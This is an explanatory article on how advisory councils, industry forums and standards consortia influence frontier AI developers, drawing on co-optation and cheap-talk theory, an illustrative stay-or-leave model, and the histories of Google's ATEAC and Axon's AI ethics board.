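# Advisory councils, industry forums and standards consortia in the governance of frontier AI developers

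## What advisory councils, industry forums and standards consortia do

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do. Lawmakers and the industry need a more precise definition, and theirs differ. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), whose text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its heavier duties apply only to "large" developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. *Our mission*, from the industry's Frontier Model Forum, uses a standard that changes as models improve, defining a frontier model as one that outperforms every other model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. A fixed number of operations covers more companies as computing gets cheaper, and the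 California law requires a state department to review its definitions every year from 2027.

Some outside influence on frontier AI developers comes from bodies that give advice, convene meetings or set voluntary standards. Consultative governance means steering a company through bodies whose advice or standards it is free to reject. The host of such a body is the company, group of companies or government that sets it up, appoints its members and receives its advice.

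### Between company policy and binding law

Consultative governance is distinct from internal policy, which a company writes and can rewrite itself. Many developers have a frontier safety policy, which names the capabilities the company would consider dangerous in a model and the precautions it would then take. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies that had published one by December 2025, while twenty had promised to under the commitments of the 2024 AI summit in Seoul.

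SB 53, by contrast, is binding law. It requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, and all frontier developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, with civil penalties for violations. Even so, an analysis by the California State Assembly describes the bill's approach as "very light-touch". Australia intends to go further. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced a regulator that would enforce legislated standards, with financial penalties, on every frontier AI company operating in the country, according to Boston 25 News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach*.

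Consultative bodies fall between internal policy and law, because they include outsiders but their host can refuse their advice without being fined. Governments also work this way when they prefer voluntary cooperation to legal requirements. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the AI Security Institute, the British state body that tests frontier models, explained which new practices it thinks most urgent and added that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements". It hopes that best practice, worked out with the developers, could later inform formal technical standards.

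However, an industry group's voluntary recommendations can become legally binding on a developer through SB 53, even though the group has no power to bind anyone itself. The law requires a large developer's framework to describe how the company approaches national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". The developer doesn't have to adopt those practices, but if it writes one into its framework, it must comply with it and may not mislead the public about whether it does. By August 2026, three US states had enacted statutes on frontier safety frameworks, according to ARI (2026), an organisation that campaigns for federal AI legislation.

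### Three forms

The simplest form is the company advisory council, in which a single company chooses outside experts to advise it. OpenAI announced one in October 2025, with members from fields such as psychology, paediatrics and human-computer interaction. OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) describes their role as advising, posing questions and helping define healthy interaction with AI, and adds, "We remain responsible for the decisions we make". Two months earlier, Anthropic had appointed a council for national security and the public sector. Its members are former senators and officials who bring connections as well as expertise, and the company also wants their help with government partnerships and industry standards.

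Governments also host councils, where developers may give the advice. Morris (2024) reported in *Sam Altman, Jensen Huang, and more join the federal AI safety board* that a US advisory board included the heads of OpenAI and the chipmaker Nvidia.

An industry forum is a body that competitors set up among themselves. The Frontier Model Forum, which several leading developers founded in 2023, is a non-profit under section 501(c)(6) of the US tax code, the section for trade associations. Representatives of the member firms make up its operating board. Its *Membership* criteria require a firm to show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale and that it has a track record on safety, which in practice excludes universities and campaign groups. The forum's output is shared practice and information, and its *Publications* include briefs on thresholds for safety frameworks, security practices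 for AI agents, and how firms share information and report incidents.

A standards consortium writes specifications that companies may adopt or laws may cite. Ideally, these are exact enough for an outsider to check whether a company meets them. The consortium's members can be companies, independent specialists and officials. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) argues that state institutes should be included in this work because they combine technical staff with a government's power to bring parties together.

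The leading developers do not yet have a consortium of their own. In September 2026, OpenAI said it was working on a standards body with other large AI companies (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). The model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, describes FINRA as an industry-funded self-regulatory organisation that oversees US brokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. Self-regulatory organisations are run by an industry and set and enforce rules for their own members. The AI companies plan to start their body without government oversight and hope to launch it by early 2027 at the latest, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

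Some bodies combine more than one form. The Partnership on AI is a multi-stakeholder body, with members from companies, civil society and academia, and it has also appointed an advisory council to check the independence and rigour of its work.

### Five design choices

Councils with similar names can differ greatly in what they are able to do. In *How to design an AI ethics board*, Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) work through the reasoning behind one kind of body, the ethics board, which they define as "a collective body intended to promote an organization's ethical behavior". They sort the design options under five headings: responsibilities, legal structure, membership, decision-making and resources. Their paper makes an argument about design but does not test it. They had only a handful of boards to study, and much of the detail comes from one, Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on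 what may stay up on Facebook and Instagram.

A board's responsibilities come first because everything else about it depends on them. It could advise the directors, oversee the release of models and research, support risk assessments, review the company's overall risk management, interpret its ethics principles, or receive whistleblowers. Schuett and colleagues consider the decision to release a model one of the most important points at which to intervene. They also warn that other teams may assess risks less thoroughly because they count on the board to catch what they miss. This danger is greatest when the board has time only for a quick check.

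The choice between an internal and an external board is a trade-off between information and independence. An internal board consists of employees, who know the company and can ask colleagues for information. But senior management can dissolve it at will, and its members have little protection if they argue against something profitable. An external board is a separate legal entity or a group of outsiders under contract. It can take the public's side more easily, but it learns about the company more slowly and depends on what the company tells it. Schuett and colleagues expect few companies to accept a strong external board, because it would weaken their own control.

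On membership, they put most weight on the first appointments. A dispute over two members led Google to close its 2019 council about a week after announcing it. They suggest that a formation committee choose the first members and that the board choose their successors. Removing a member should require a special majority, and should never be a response to how that member decided a case. None of the external boards they looked at seemed to require full-time work, and the ethics board of Axon, the maker of Tasers, held two official meetings a year. A board that meets this rarely can comment on a strategy, but it could hardly review each model before release.

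A quorum or majority set too high makes a board less likely to act, and a board that can meet only when the company calls it is of little use in an emergency. Whether the board's decisions are binding matters more than these procedural rules. An external board can bind a company by contract, but the worst legal consequence for a company that defies it is liability for breach. In 2023 Meta's board was the only one Schuett and colleagues knew of that could make binding decisions. A purely advisory board can publish its advice, and its members can resign publicly. Employees may threaten to leave in support, and shareholders may put pressure on management.

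An ethics board's resources include money, information and access to outside experts. Information is probably the hardest to secure. A company can withhold material, delay it, or bury the important part in a long document, and may do some of this unintentionally. Schuett and colleagues advise boards to draw on several sources of information and build relationships with a few employees they trust. In their view, an ethics board mostly supports or duplicates work that others in the company already do, but is valuable as an extra layer of defence when the stakes are high.

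### Six questions to ask of any such body

For an outsider who wants to judge a particular council, forum or consortium, these choices come down to six questions.

1. Who appoints the members? A host that picks them may shape the agenda too. When Canada's government appointed a new AI advisory council in October 2026, it said that the prime minister would take an active part in setting the agenda, as reported in AM800 CKLW's *Prime Minister Mark Carney to take 'active role'*.

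2. What may members see? An access right is a guaranteed right to see models, documents or staff, without a right to decide. Lacking one, members see what the host chooses to show. Developers have promised to share some details that are too sensitive to publish with "trusted actors", but the passage in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025) gives as its examples home governments and the bodies they appoint, not company councils. Some seats carry access and no vote: the OpenAI Foundation named the safety researcher Paul Christiano a non-voting observer on the board of OpenAI's operating company, though he also joined the Foundation's own board and its safety committee.

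3. What may members decide? A decision right is the power to make or block a decision, as opposed to commenting on it. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has one, since it can appoint a majority of the company's board, according to CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*. On major decisions about AI risk the same trustees only advise.

4. Who pays? A host that pays directly can use the money as leverage. Meta puts funds for several years into a trust, which then finances its Oversight Board, at about $20 million a year by the figure Schuett and colleagues give.

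5. What reaches the public? Axon's board published two annual reports. The European Commission's expert forum on frontier AI, which scheduled its first meeting for April 2026, works under the Chatham House Rule, according to OpenMined, a non-profit with a seat there. Participants may use what they hear but may not say who said it, so outsiders will struggle to learn which members asked for what.

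6. Who can end the body, and how? Schuett and colleagues treat this only in passing, yet a host that can close a body the day after a quarrel has a strong hand during the quarrel. Members can bring a body down as well: nine of the eleven on Axon's board resigned in 2022.

The answers describe what a body could do. Whether it changed anything depends on uptake, meaning a change in the host's conduct that matches the advice and that an observer can trace to it with some confidence. Tracing the change to the advice is hard. OpenAI credits experts who later joined its council with helping to decide which parental controls to build first and with shaping the tone of the messages that tell parents a teenager may be in distress. That may well be true, and such experts are good at this kind of work. But OpenAI is the only source for the claim, and the consultation took place informally, before the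 council existed. Uptake is easier to establish when members publish their advice before the host acts, and it is more significant when following the advice requires the host to give something up.

### Why hosts set them up, and what critics suspect

The reason hosts most readily give for setting up these bodies is expertise. OpenAI cites its members' decades of research on how technology affects emotion and mental health, and Anthropic cites experience of government that a young software company lacks. Another reason is legitimacy. Schuett and colleagues argue that a board with some independence is a more credible commitment than a promise, and that having one may make the company look more responsible. A body can also give early warning of risks. People with different backgrounds are more likely to notice an unprecedented risk, and an engineer who has found a safety flaw might report it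 to a trusted board even if she would not tell a manager intent on the launch.

Critics suspect that these bodies serve mainly to improve companies' reputations. "Ethics washing" usually refers to principles that serve mainly as publicity, but the term fits boards just as well. Schuett and colleagues themselves note that celebrity members add glamour a company can use. When the Frontier Model Forum began in 2023, Harrison Dupré wrote "Because self-regulation always goes so well!" in *OpenAI and Google Form New Group to Self-Regulate Their AI*.

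The more serious suspicion is that a working voluntary body gives legislators a reason to wait. In October 2026, about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, wrote in an open letter that the industry's voluntary commitments were not enough. They asked for a body that would set containment standards for the whole industry and publish serious incidents, according to Infostart's *Tudósok százai így tennének pórázt az AI-ra* (2026). Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with them, did not sign because he sees the recent incidents mainly as engineering failures. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer but make it enforceable* (2026) takes a middle position, arguing that governments should accept the companies' offer to write common standards, provided that officials and civil society join the process and someone can enforce the result.

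Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have each published a blueprint for federal legislation, as ARI notes. Stan (2026) writes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the companies wanted federal oversight before they turned to a body of their own. This record doesn't fit the view that they are simply stalling for time, but a company can sincerely want a law and still prefer to write the standards that the law will cite.

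Hosts probably have mixed motives in most cases, and a founding announcement is poor evidence for any of them. Whatever the host intends, a critic who is invited must decide whether to join and argue (voice), at the risk of lending their name to decisions made elsewhere (co-optation), and when to leave (exit).

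## Why consultation may absorb critics or give them influence

The suspicion that organisations admit critics in order to weaken them is much older than the AI industry. Its classic source is *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), by the sociologist Philip Selznick. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) was a US federal corporation that built dams, sold electricity and promoted better farming in a poor part of the South. Its leaders said they worked through local institutions and did not impose plans from Washington, and Selznick studied how this policy affected the agency.

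### Sharing responsibility or sharing power

Selznick used "co-optation" to mean an organisation taking new people into its leadership or policymaking to avert a threat to its stability or existence. He distinguished formal from informal co-optation. In formal co-optation, the organisation creates public positions, such as seats on a committee, because it needs to appear legitimate or to have a way to reach the people it deals with. The newcomers share responsibility for the organisation's actions but have little power over them. For example, the TVA's farm programme worked through local associations of farmers who helped run it, while officials kept control of policy.

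In informal co-optation, an organisation gives real power to people who could otherwise harm it, usually without publicising it. The TVA left most of its farm programme to the region's agricultural colleges. The colleges' advisers to farmers had close ties to a powerful lobby, the American Farm Bureau Federation, and tended to serve better-off farmers. The TVA gained local allies, who then shaped its policies. It gave up much of its plan to keep broad strips of land around its reservoirs in public ownership, and it sided with the colleges against other federal agencies that worked with poorer farmers.

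So co-optation can change the organization as well as its critics. An AI company that fills a council with prominent critics may share blame with them but not power, while an investor or government customer with no council seat may get the company to change its policy. The colleges and the Farm Bureau already had power before the TVA approached them, which may help explain their influence over it.

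Selznick's account rests on one agency, the TVA, and historians have disputed it. *Power Plays*, a later reanalysis of the agency's creation and early development, puts more weight on conflicts within the New Deal and on what its publisher calls "ruthless domination". If that is right, the TVA's policies depended less on gradual accommodation than on who won particular conflicts.

### Arnstein's ladder

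In *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, Arnstein (1969) ranks forms of participation by how much power they give people over the result. Her examples come from US urban antipoverty programmes, especially Model Cities, in which city governments used federal money to plan the renewal of poor neighbourhoods. On the two lowest of her eight rungs, manipulation and therapy, officials use committees to win support or treat residents' complaints as personal problems to cure. She calls these two rungs "nonparticipation" and the next three, informing, consultation and placation, tokenism. Residents have real power only on the top three rungs: partnership, delegated power and citizen control.

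Sherry Arnstein's "A Ladder of Citizen Participation" calls consultation on its own a "window-dressing ritual". On the next rung up, placation, people can advise as much as they like, but the powerholders keep the right to decide. Placation describes most company advisory councils fairly well, including OpenAI's, whose founding announcement reserved all decisions to the company.

However, participation on a low rung can still lead to change. In Denver, planners had assumed poor residents needed consumer education because local shopkeepers overcharged them. The residents explained that the same shops gave credit and advice, and were often the only nearby places to cash a welfare cheque. The planners and residents agreed to create credit institutions instead. This was full uptake without any transfer of power. The residents knew something the planners did not, and the planners seem to have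 had little to lose by listening.

The city of Philadelphia wrote an application of more than 400 pages and asked community leaders to endorse it at a hastily called meeting. A residents' spokesman threatened to organise a protest unless they got time to review it. The residents then replaced the section that gave them a weak advisory role with one that gave them a share of power, and the city submitted their version word for word. It gave the residents' organisation five of the eleven seats on the policy committee and more than $20,000 a month, partly to pay for its own planners and organisers. No plan could go to the city council until the city had settled its differences with the residents, though the council kept a final veto.

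Arnstein estimated that only about fifteen of the first seventy-five Model Cities shared power to any significant degree. In all but one of those, citizens had won this through angry demands. She thought partnership worked best when residents had an organised base to which their leaders answered, money to pay those leaders, and technical staff they could hire and fire. By this standard, even eminent experts on an AI company's council are in a weak position, because they usually answer to no constituency and the company controls most of the information.

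Arnstein's ladder is a simplification, as she said herself. There might be 150 rungs, and neither officials nor residents are a single bloc. Officials may hire people from poor communities to silence them or because they value their skills, so a job or a seat is not in itself evidence of co-optation. The ladder also treats more power as better, which is plausible for residents whose homes are at stake but less obvious for a psychologist whom a company has asked about the wording of a message.

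### Why advice loses information

Even a host that sincerely wants to learn from its advisers faces an obstacle if its goals differ from theirs. Crawford and Sobel (1982) modeled this problem mathematically in *Strategic Information Transmission*. In their model, a better-informed sender gives a message to a receiver, who then takes an action that affects them both. The sender can do no better than report which of several ranges the truth falls in.

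In a simple version of the model, an adviser knows how dangerous a new AI system is on a scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely beforehand. The company wants its level of precaution to match the danger, while the adviser wants it to be higher by a fixed amount, b. Each one's loss is the square of the difference between the level of precaution taken and the level they wanted. The adviser can say anything without penalty, and the company can't check whether it is true.

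Suppose danger is measured from 0 to 1 and the adviser always wants precautions 0.1 higher than the company does, so b is 0.1. An adviser who sees a danger of 0.5 would like to report 0.6, and the company, knowing this, discounts exact figures. The most informative messages it can still trust are "below 0.3" and "above 0.3", and it responds with precautions of 0.15 and 0.65, the middle of each range. An adviser who sees a danger of exactly 0.3 wants a precaution of 0.4, which is equally far from both, so advisers on either side of the line have no reason to lie. A smaller b allows more precise messages, with up to three ranges at 0.05 and seven at 0.01. Once b reaches 0.25, the adviser's messages convey no information.

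Advice generally carries less information as the interests of sender and receiver diverge. Crawford and Sobel found that the receiver does better on average as their preferences become more similar, provided that both sides settle on the most informative equilibrium. They might not, because there is always another equilibrium in which the receiver ignores every message and the sender therefore has no reason to say anything useful. Crawford and Sobel's theorem that messages take the form of ranges still holds, although *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrected part of its proof.

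A company has a respectable reason to appoint advisers who broadly share its aims, since it can take what they say more nearly at face value. But a company that only wanted a quiet council would appoint the same people. In either case, the company would miss whatever only its opponents know. Council members face a similar problem when a company briefs them on an unreleased model. The company knows more about the model than they do, and they have reason to discount what it tells them.

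*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a separate family of models in which people can withhold information but cannot falsify it. If listeners know that a document exists and treat silence as bad news, withholding it becomes less attractive. A council's right of access can have the same effect. Members who are entitled to see the test results don't need to trust the company's summary of them, and they can support their advice with findings that the company can check.

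### What an insider can gain

One reason for a critic to join an advisory council is to learn what a company is planning, which campaigners outside it often have to guess. A council member may learn which tests the company ran, which teams objected and which decision is still open. She can then make a request that someone is able to grant. She may also find employees who share her concern and can raise it in meetings she isn't invited to. Her advice can work without a vote, as it did in Denver. If it fails, she can resign publicly, with more authority than a critic who was never inside.

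The economist Albert Hirschman analysed the last of these powers in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Unhappy customers and members can leave an organisation (exit) or complain (voice), and he asked when each response leads the organisation to improve. Complaints have force because managers know that people they ignore may leave. But if leaving is too easy, those who care most about quality may go first, and the organisation loses the people who would have complained most effectively. Loyalty can help by keeping them long enough to try voice.

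Hirschman also described how voice could fail, using the example of officials in President Johnson's administration who doubted the Vietnam War and became its accepted in-house dissenters. Their colleagues could predict their objections and discount them, while the dissenters felt that they had done their duty. Many stayed because they thought that things would get worse without them. Unlike a customer who changes shops, an official who resigns still lives with the results of the policy. Leaving would likewise not protect a critic who believes that an AI company's models could endanger everyone.

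Hirschman later said that his 1970 book had treated voice as typically requiring time, effort and perhaps money, and exit as generally free of such burdens except where loyalty was present. The protests after the US invasion of Cambodia and the shootings at Kent State University in 1970 reminded him that people sometimes want to speak out for its own sake. For this reason, some council members will press a hopeless case long after the likely benefit stops justifying the effort, while others may enjoy having their say so much that they stop asking whether it changed anything.

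### Ethics washing and ethics bashing

Critics of the AI industry who argue against joining consultative bodies often accuse companies of "ethics washing". The philosopher Thomas Metzinger made this charge in 2019, after serving on the European Union's expert group on AI. He argued that companies cultivate debates about ethics to distract the public and delay effective regulation. Tafani, in *What's wrong with AI ethics narratives*, goes further. She describes work on fair algorithms and on aligning AI with human values as "a tool of distraction to avoid legal regulation". In her view, companies turn political questions into technical ones and replace law with self-regulation because a real solution to structural injustice would cost them too much.

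Tafani's argument makes one claim about what companies intend and another about how their ethics work affects legislation. The intention is hard to establish, but the effect is easier to investigate because legislators often explain why they are not acting. If they cite a voluntary body as the reason, that body has delayed the law, whatever its founders intended. The argument is too sweeping to settle either claim for any particular council.

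In *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, Bietti (2020) accepts that ethics washing is on the rise but thinks that some of its critics have overreacted. By "ethics bashing" she means reducing ethics to ethics boards and self-governance schemes, and dismissing it along with them. These critics, she argues, see moral philosophy as a cover for bad conduct, a rival to political organising, or an academic exercise of no practical use. She regards moral philosophy as a way of inquiring into any practice, including setting up ethics boards.

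Bietti's point that moral philosophy does not require any particular governance structure is a good defence of ethics, but it does not defend ethics boards, since a philosopher could join a council and conclude that it ought not to exist. Green (2021) gives a more useful account of the dispute. Hardly anyone opposes being ethical, so the central disagreement is over what "ethics" entails and who gets to define it. A company that hosts a council usually does much of the defining when it sets the agenda. It may ask members how a chatbot should speak to a distressed teenager, but never whether it should sell the chatbot to teenagers. Members could then give excellent advice and see the company follow all of it, yet have no influence over the decision that troubled them most.

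In a more recent reply to critics, *Ethics-washing and Us-washing*, Harcourt (2026) argues that criticism of AI can become a way to hide our own responsibility for the values and behaviour these systems embody. This is a fair warning to the public, but it does little to excuse a host, which still chooses what to build and whose advice to take.

### A model of staying or leaving

The arguments so far suggest that a critic's decision to stay depends on several things at once, and only one of them is influence. A small model can separate them. It is an illustration, with invented numbers and no published study behind it. A member stays on a council as long as

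qB + S − L ≥ E

Here q is the probability she assigns to the host accepting her next request, and B is the value of that acceptance to her. S stands for the private benefits of membership, such as fees, status, interesting colleagues and early knowledge of the technology. L is what she loses by lending her name to the host, and E is the value of what she could achieve by campaigning outside.

She doesn't know how receptive the host is, so she learns from experience. If she starts by considering every acceptance rate from 0 to 100% equally likely, Laplace's rule of succession gives q = 1/(n + 2) after n refusals and no acceptances. Her estimate starts at one half, then drops to one third after the first refusal and one quarter after the second. The table uses B = 60, L = 8 and E = 10, and shows the value of staying (the left side of the inequality) for members who differ only in their private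 benefits. A member leaves when that value falls below 10.

| Refusals so far | Expected chance of uptake | Value of staying if S = 5 | Value of staying if S = 10 | Value of staying if S = 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 27 | 32 | 40 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 17 | 22 | 30 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 12 | 17 | 25 |
| 3 | 1/5 | 9 | 14 | 22 |
| 4 | 1/6 | 7 | 12 | 20 |
| 5 | 1/7 | 5.6 | 10.6 | 18.6 |
| 6 | 1/8 | 4.5 | 9.5 | 17.5 |

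The member with private benefits of 5 leaves after the third refusal, and the member with 10 leaves after the sixth. The member with 18 never leaves, because her private benefits are exactly 10 more than what she loses by lending her name, and 10 is the most she could achieve outside. She would stay even if she were certain that the host would refuse everything.

A council made up of people like her would look healthy, with good attendance and no resignations, even if the host had never taken its advice. So a council can be stable without having any influence. If all three members sat on the same council, each departure would also make it easier for the host to deal with, even though the host had dismissed no one.

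Members who stay for a long time aren't necessarily there for the perks. If the member with private benefits of 5 valued uptake at 120 instead of 60, she would stay until the eighth refusal. Hirschman's officials likewise stayed because so much was at stake. An outsider who sees only how long someone has served can't tell her from a member who likes the status. A resignation is ambiguous too, because a member may leave even an influential council when a new law or campaign makes outside work more valuable.

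### When the host gives way

So far the host has only refused, but it also has its own interests to weigh. Gehlbach's *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice* adds the leaders' choices to the theory. It treats exit as a burdensome decision that an organisation's leaders can prevent by choosing a suitable policy. Preventing exit produces a gain, and voice entitles members to a share of it. Developing voice is also burdensome, so members will not always do it.

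In the illustration's terms, a host that cares only about its own losses concedes when it would lose less by conceding than the expected loss from a public exit, which is the chance that a refusal will make a member leave multiplied by the damage if she does. Suppose that the host would lose 20 by conceding and 50 from a public resignation, and that it knows it is dealing with the member whose private benefits are 5. It can safely refuse her first two requests, but a third refusal would drive her out, so it accepts the third request. By the same learning rule, her estimate of the chance that her next request will succeed rises to two fifths. The host can now refuse four more times before it has to concede again, at her eighth request.

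She will feel that she has some influence, and she does, because the host would not have made either concession without her. But the host accepts only two requests in eight, and only because each costs less than losing her. If a request would cost the host 80, perhaps because it means withdrawing a profitable product, the host lets her leave. The host never needs to concede anything to the member with private benefits of 18. The result is close to what Arnstein called placation.

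This assumes that the host can judge the member accurately and that she never works out what it is doing. If she worked it out, she could name her terms in advance and say publicly what would make her resign. The best time may be before she joins, while the host still needs her name. Philadelphia's residents bargained at that point, when the city had finished its application and was asking for their endorsement.

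The illustration also treats members one at a time, but they may leave together. Losing most of a council at once probably does more damage than the same resignations spread over several years, so members who act together can ask for more. Each may hesitate to resign first, but once one has, the others may find it more embarrassing to stay. That raises L for all of them, and one resignation can lead to others.

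Members may also disagree about what to ask for. A specialist in child safety may want stricter age checks, while a privacy advocate on the same council objects to the data those checks would require. The host can follow whichever advice suits it and truthfully say that it listened to its experts.

People's goals can also change during consultation. After two years of briefings, a member may care less about a demand she once thought essential, either because she has learned why it would not work or because she has come to see things as her hosts do. She may not be able to tell which. The host's goals can shift too, as the Tennessee Valley Authority's did once its allies were running its farm programme, and it may then want to grant a request it has refused several times.

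## Google's and Axon's outside ethics boards

Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council (ATEAC) on 26 March 2019 and dissolved it on 4 April, before its first meeting. Axon's AI Ethics Board advised the company for four years, until nine of its members resigned in June 2022. Axon makes Tasers, body cameras and software for the police. It is not a frontier AI developer, but this section includes its board because the board's record is unusually full. The members published the terms on which they served, much of their advice, a vote that the company disregarded and their reasons for leaving.

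### A council that never met

Google wanted the council to help it apply the AI principles it had adopted in 2018. According to Time, it wrote those principles after an employee rebellion forced it to retreat from a military cloud-computing contract. *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (Walker, 2019) named the council's eight members, who included a philosopher, a mathematician, a retired diplomat, the head of a drone company, and Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Google planned to hold four meetings in 2019 and publish a summary of the discussions.

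The council would have had no power to bind Google. In *What we lost when we lost Google ATEAC*, the AI researcher Joanna Bryson (2019), one of its members, wrote that Google hoped the members would "stress test" a face recognition policy its own staff had written. Google planned to spend a full day on this at the first meeting, at least a quarter of the time it expected from members for the whole year. It told Bryson that it had looked for people who knew things its staff did not and would speak bluntly, but who would also listen and change their minds.

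On 1 April, a group of employees published a petition to remove James, whom they called "vocally anti-trans, anti-LGBTQ, and anti-immigrant" (Common Dreams, 2019). Engadget's *Google dissolves newly formed AI ethics board* quotes their argument that AI does most harm to people who are already marginalised. Their examples were systems that fail to recognise trans people and surveillance that profiles immigrants. They wanted representatives of vulnerable communities at the centre of such a council, and thought that appointing James endorsed her views. Someone at Google had defended her appointment as "diversity of thought", and the petitioners said this weaponised the language of diversity (Boing Boing, 2019).

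Almost a thousand people, including academics and others from outside the company, had signed the petition by the time MIT Technology Review (2019) reported on it that day. The Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Letter from Google employees calling for the removal of Kay Cole James* (2019) reports that 2,476 Google employees eventually signed. A smaller dispute concerned Dyan Gibbens, the head of the drone company, whose presence revived the staff's quarrel over military uses of Google's AI.

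By then the council had lost Alessandro Acquisti, an economist at Carnegie Mellon University who studies privacy. The petitioners wrote that a professor had resigned, and VentureBeat also reported a resignation. However, The Register's *Back to drawing board as Google cans AI ethics council* (2019) quotes his 30 March announcement that he had "declined the invitation". Google had already published his name, so a refusal would have looked like a resignation to outsiders. If his wording is exact, Google had announced him as a member without his final agreement.

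### Why two members stayed

Bryson stayed because she thought she could do some good. She told The Register that "bullying and shunning" were not solutions and that she would have tried to persuade James if they had sat in the same meetings. In her view, one could condemn hateful agendas and still think this appointment might be the least bad option for a council meant to have global influence. Luciano Floridi, the Oxford philosopher on the council, backed the petitioners' campaign and wished Google had never asked James, but he didn't want to resign before trying to make a difference. In terms of the stay-or-leave model, neither had yet seen Google refuse anything.

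The petitioners thought that James's appointment did harm whatever Google did with the council's advice, because it gave her standing as an adviser on ethics. Bryson judged the council by what it might achieve, so she put more weight on the loss of its review of Google's face recognition policy. She argued that everyone would be less safe without that review, including the communities in whose name people had attacked the council. Her claim is hard to assess because Google had not published the policy and was free to ignore the council's advice on it.

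Neither Bryson nor Floridi negotiated over the other members when they joined. Floridi said he had not known beforehand who they were. Bryson received an email listing them, but she was busy and put off looking them up. In a 2024 postscript, Bryson pointed out that James had since drawn criticism from conservatives and Donald Trump's allies, and that the Heritage Foundation had replaced her with a president who wanted to institutionalise "Trumpism". This suggests that Google could have picked a more partisan conservative, but it does not address the petitioners' complaint about James's own views.

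The petitioners had asked Google to remove one member, but Google ended the whole council. It said the council could not function as intended "in the current environment" and promised to find other ways of getting outside opinions. VentureBeat suggested that Google may have feared more direct action from its staff, tens of thousands of whom had walked out the year before. It also credited the company with listening to dissent, and both could be true. The employees had leverage that the council's members lacked, because Google could not operate without its staff. But Google did not replace the council with one that represented vulnerable communities, as the employees had wanted. The council ended before anyone could learn whether Google would have taken its advice.

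### What experts proposed instead

After the closure, a dozen experts suggested improvements in MIT Technology Review's *Hey Google, sorry you lost your ethics council*. Some of them thought Google had chosen the wrong people. Patrick Lin, who directs an ethics research group at Cal Poly, wanted more trained ethicists and noted that the council had only one philosopher. Bryson's essay partly answers this point by describing ATEAC as a technology council whose members were meant to know different things. Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, proposed that Google pay communities to review its products. The investor Ellen Pao thought people should ask who else is joining a group before they commit, because just asking can change its make-up.

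Other proposals concerned the council's powers and procedures. Sam Gregory of Witness, a human rights organisation, wanted a body that could reject projects. Rashida Richardson of the AI Now Institute also asked for real oversight authority, as well as public criteria for choosing members. Irina Raicu, who runs an internet ethics programme at Santa Clara University, doubted that four meetings a year could influence products that engineers revise continually. Kelsey Piper, whose Vox article is quoted in Boing Boing's *Googler uprising leads to shut down of AI ethics committee* (2019), suggested that a board should publish specific recommendations and that Google should say whether it had followed them, and why. Google could do this easily, and outsiders could then see which recommendations it adopted.

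A few of the experts expected little from any council. Adam Greenfield, a writer on technology, could not imagine a panel's recommendation blocking what the market demands. Os Keyes, then a doctoral student at the University of Washington, had no advice for Google and told everyone else to press their political representatives for regulation. Axon's board is a partial test of the disagreement because it already had some features the reformers wanted, including early access to products and published recommendations. It did not have a veto.

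### The terms of Axon's board

Axon founded its board in April 2018 to advise on AI in policing, and said that the board would not formally approve products. The *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019) describes how the board worked. Axon picked the first members in consultation with some of them, and later added people the board had suggested and ratified. Members included lawyers, technologists and people with experience of law enforcement. Axon also invited people from civil liberties and racial justice groups, but most declined, some because members had to sign non-disclosure agreements. About forty such groups, including the American Civil Liberties Union and the NAACP, wrote to the new board that its process would have no legitimacy unless it centred people from the most heavily policed communities.

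Axon made six commitments to the board, which the members called their operating principles. The first was to let the board discuss any new AI application or police technology that might carry substantial ethical risks before Axon launched it. Axon also promised to explain the logic of its algorithms, describe the data it trained them on and list the inputs they used. It would keep the board informed about security and privacy measures and about tools for overseeing how police used the technology. These commitments entitled the board to information and consultation but gave it no power to make decisions.

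Axon kept these promises, but its presentations took up so much of the first two meetings that members had little time to discuss them, and the board learned of one product shortly before it was due to debate it. The members saw no ill intent in this, and Axon began sending briefings in advance. It also asked the Policing Project, a non-profit centre at New York University's law school whose director, Barry Friedman, was a board member, to staff the board, and paid the centre $20,000 towards its expenses. From then on the centre largely set the agenda, in consultation with the members, so Axon gave up some of its control over what the board discussed.

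Members could each receive $5,000 a year and another $5,000 for each of the two full meetings, though some turned the honorarium down or gave it to charity. Their non-disclosure agreements let them speak freely about a technology once Axon had made it public, but required them to keep what they knew confidential if Axon abandoned the product before then. The public may therefore never learn of the board's most effective advice. Members thought they had the most influence at an early stage, and if they had talked Axon out of a bad idea then, they could not have told anyone what it was.

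### The advice Axon took

Axon most clearly followed the board's advice on face recognition. In its June 2019 report, the board concluded that the technology was not reliable enough to justify its use on body cameras and that it performed unequally across races, genders and other groups. It asked Axon not to develop products for face matching, which identifies a person by comparing their face with a database. The request covered body cameras and Axon's online storage system for police evidence.

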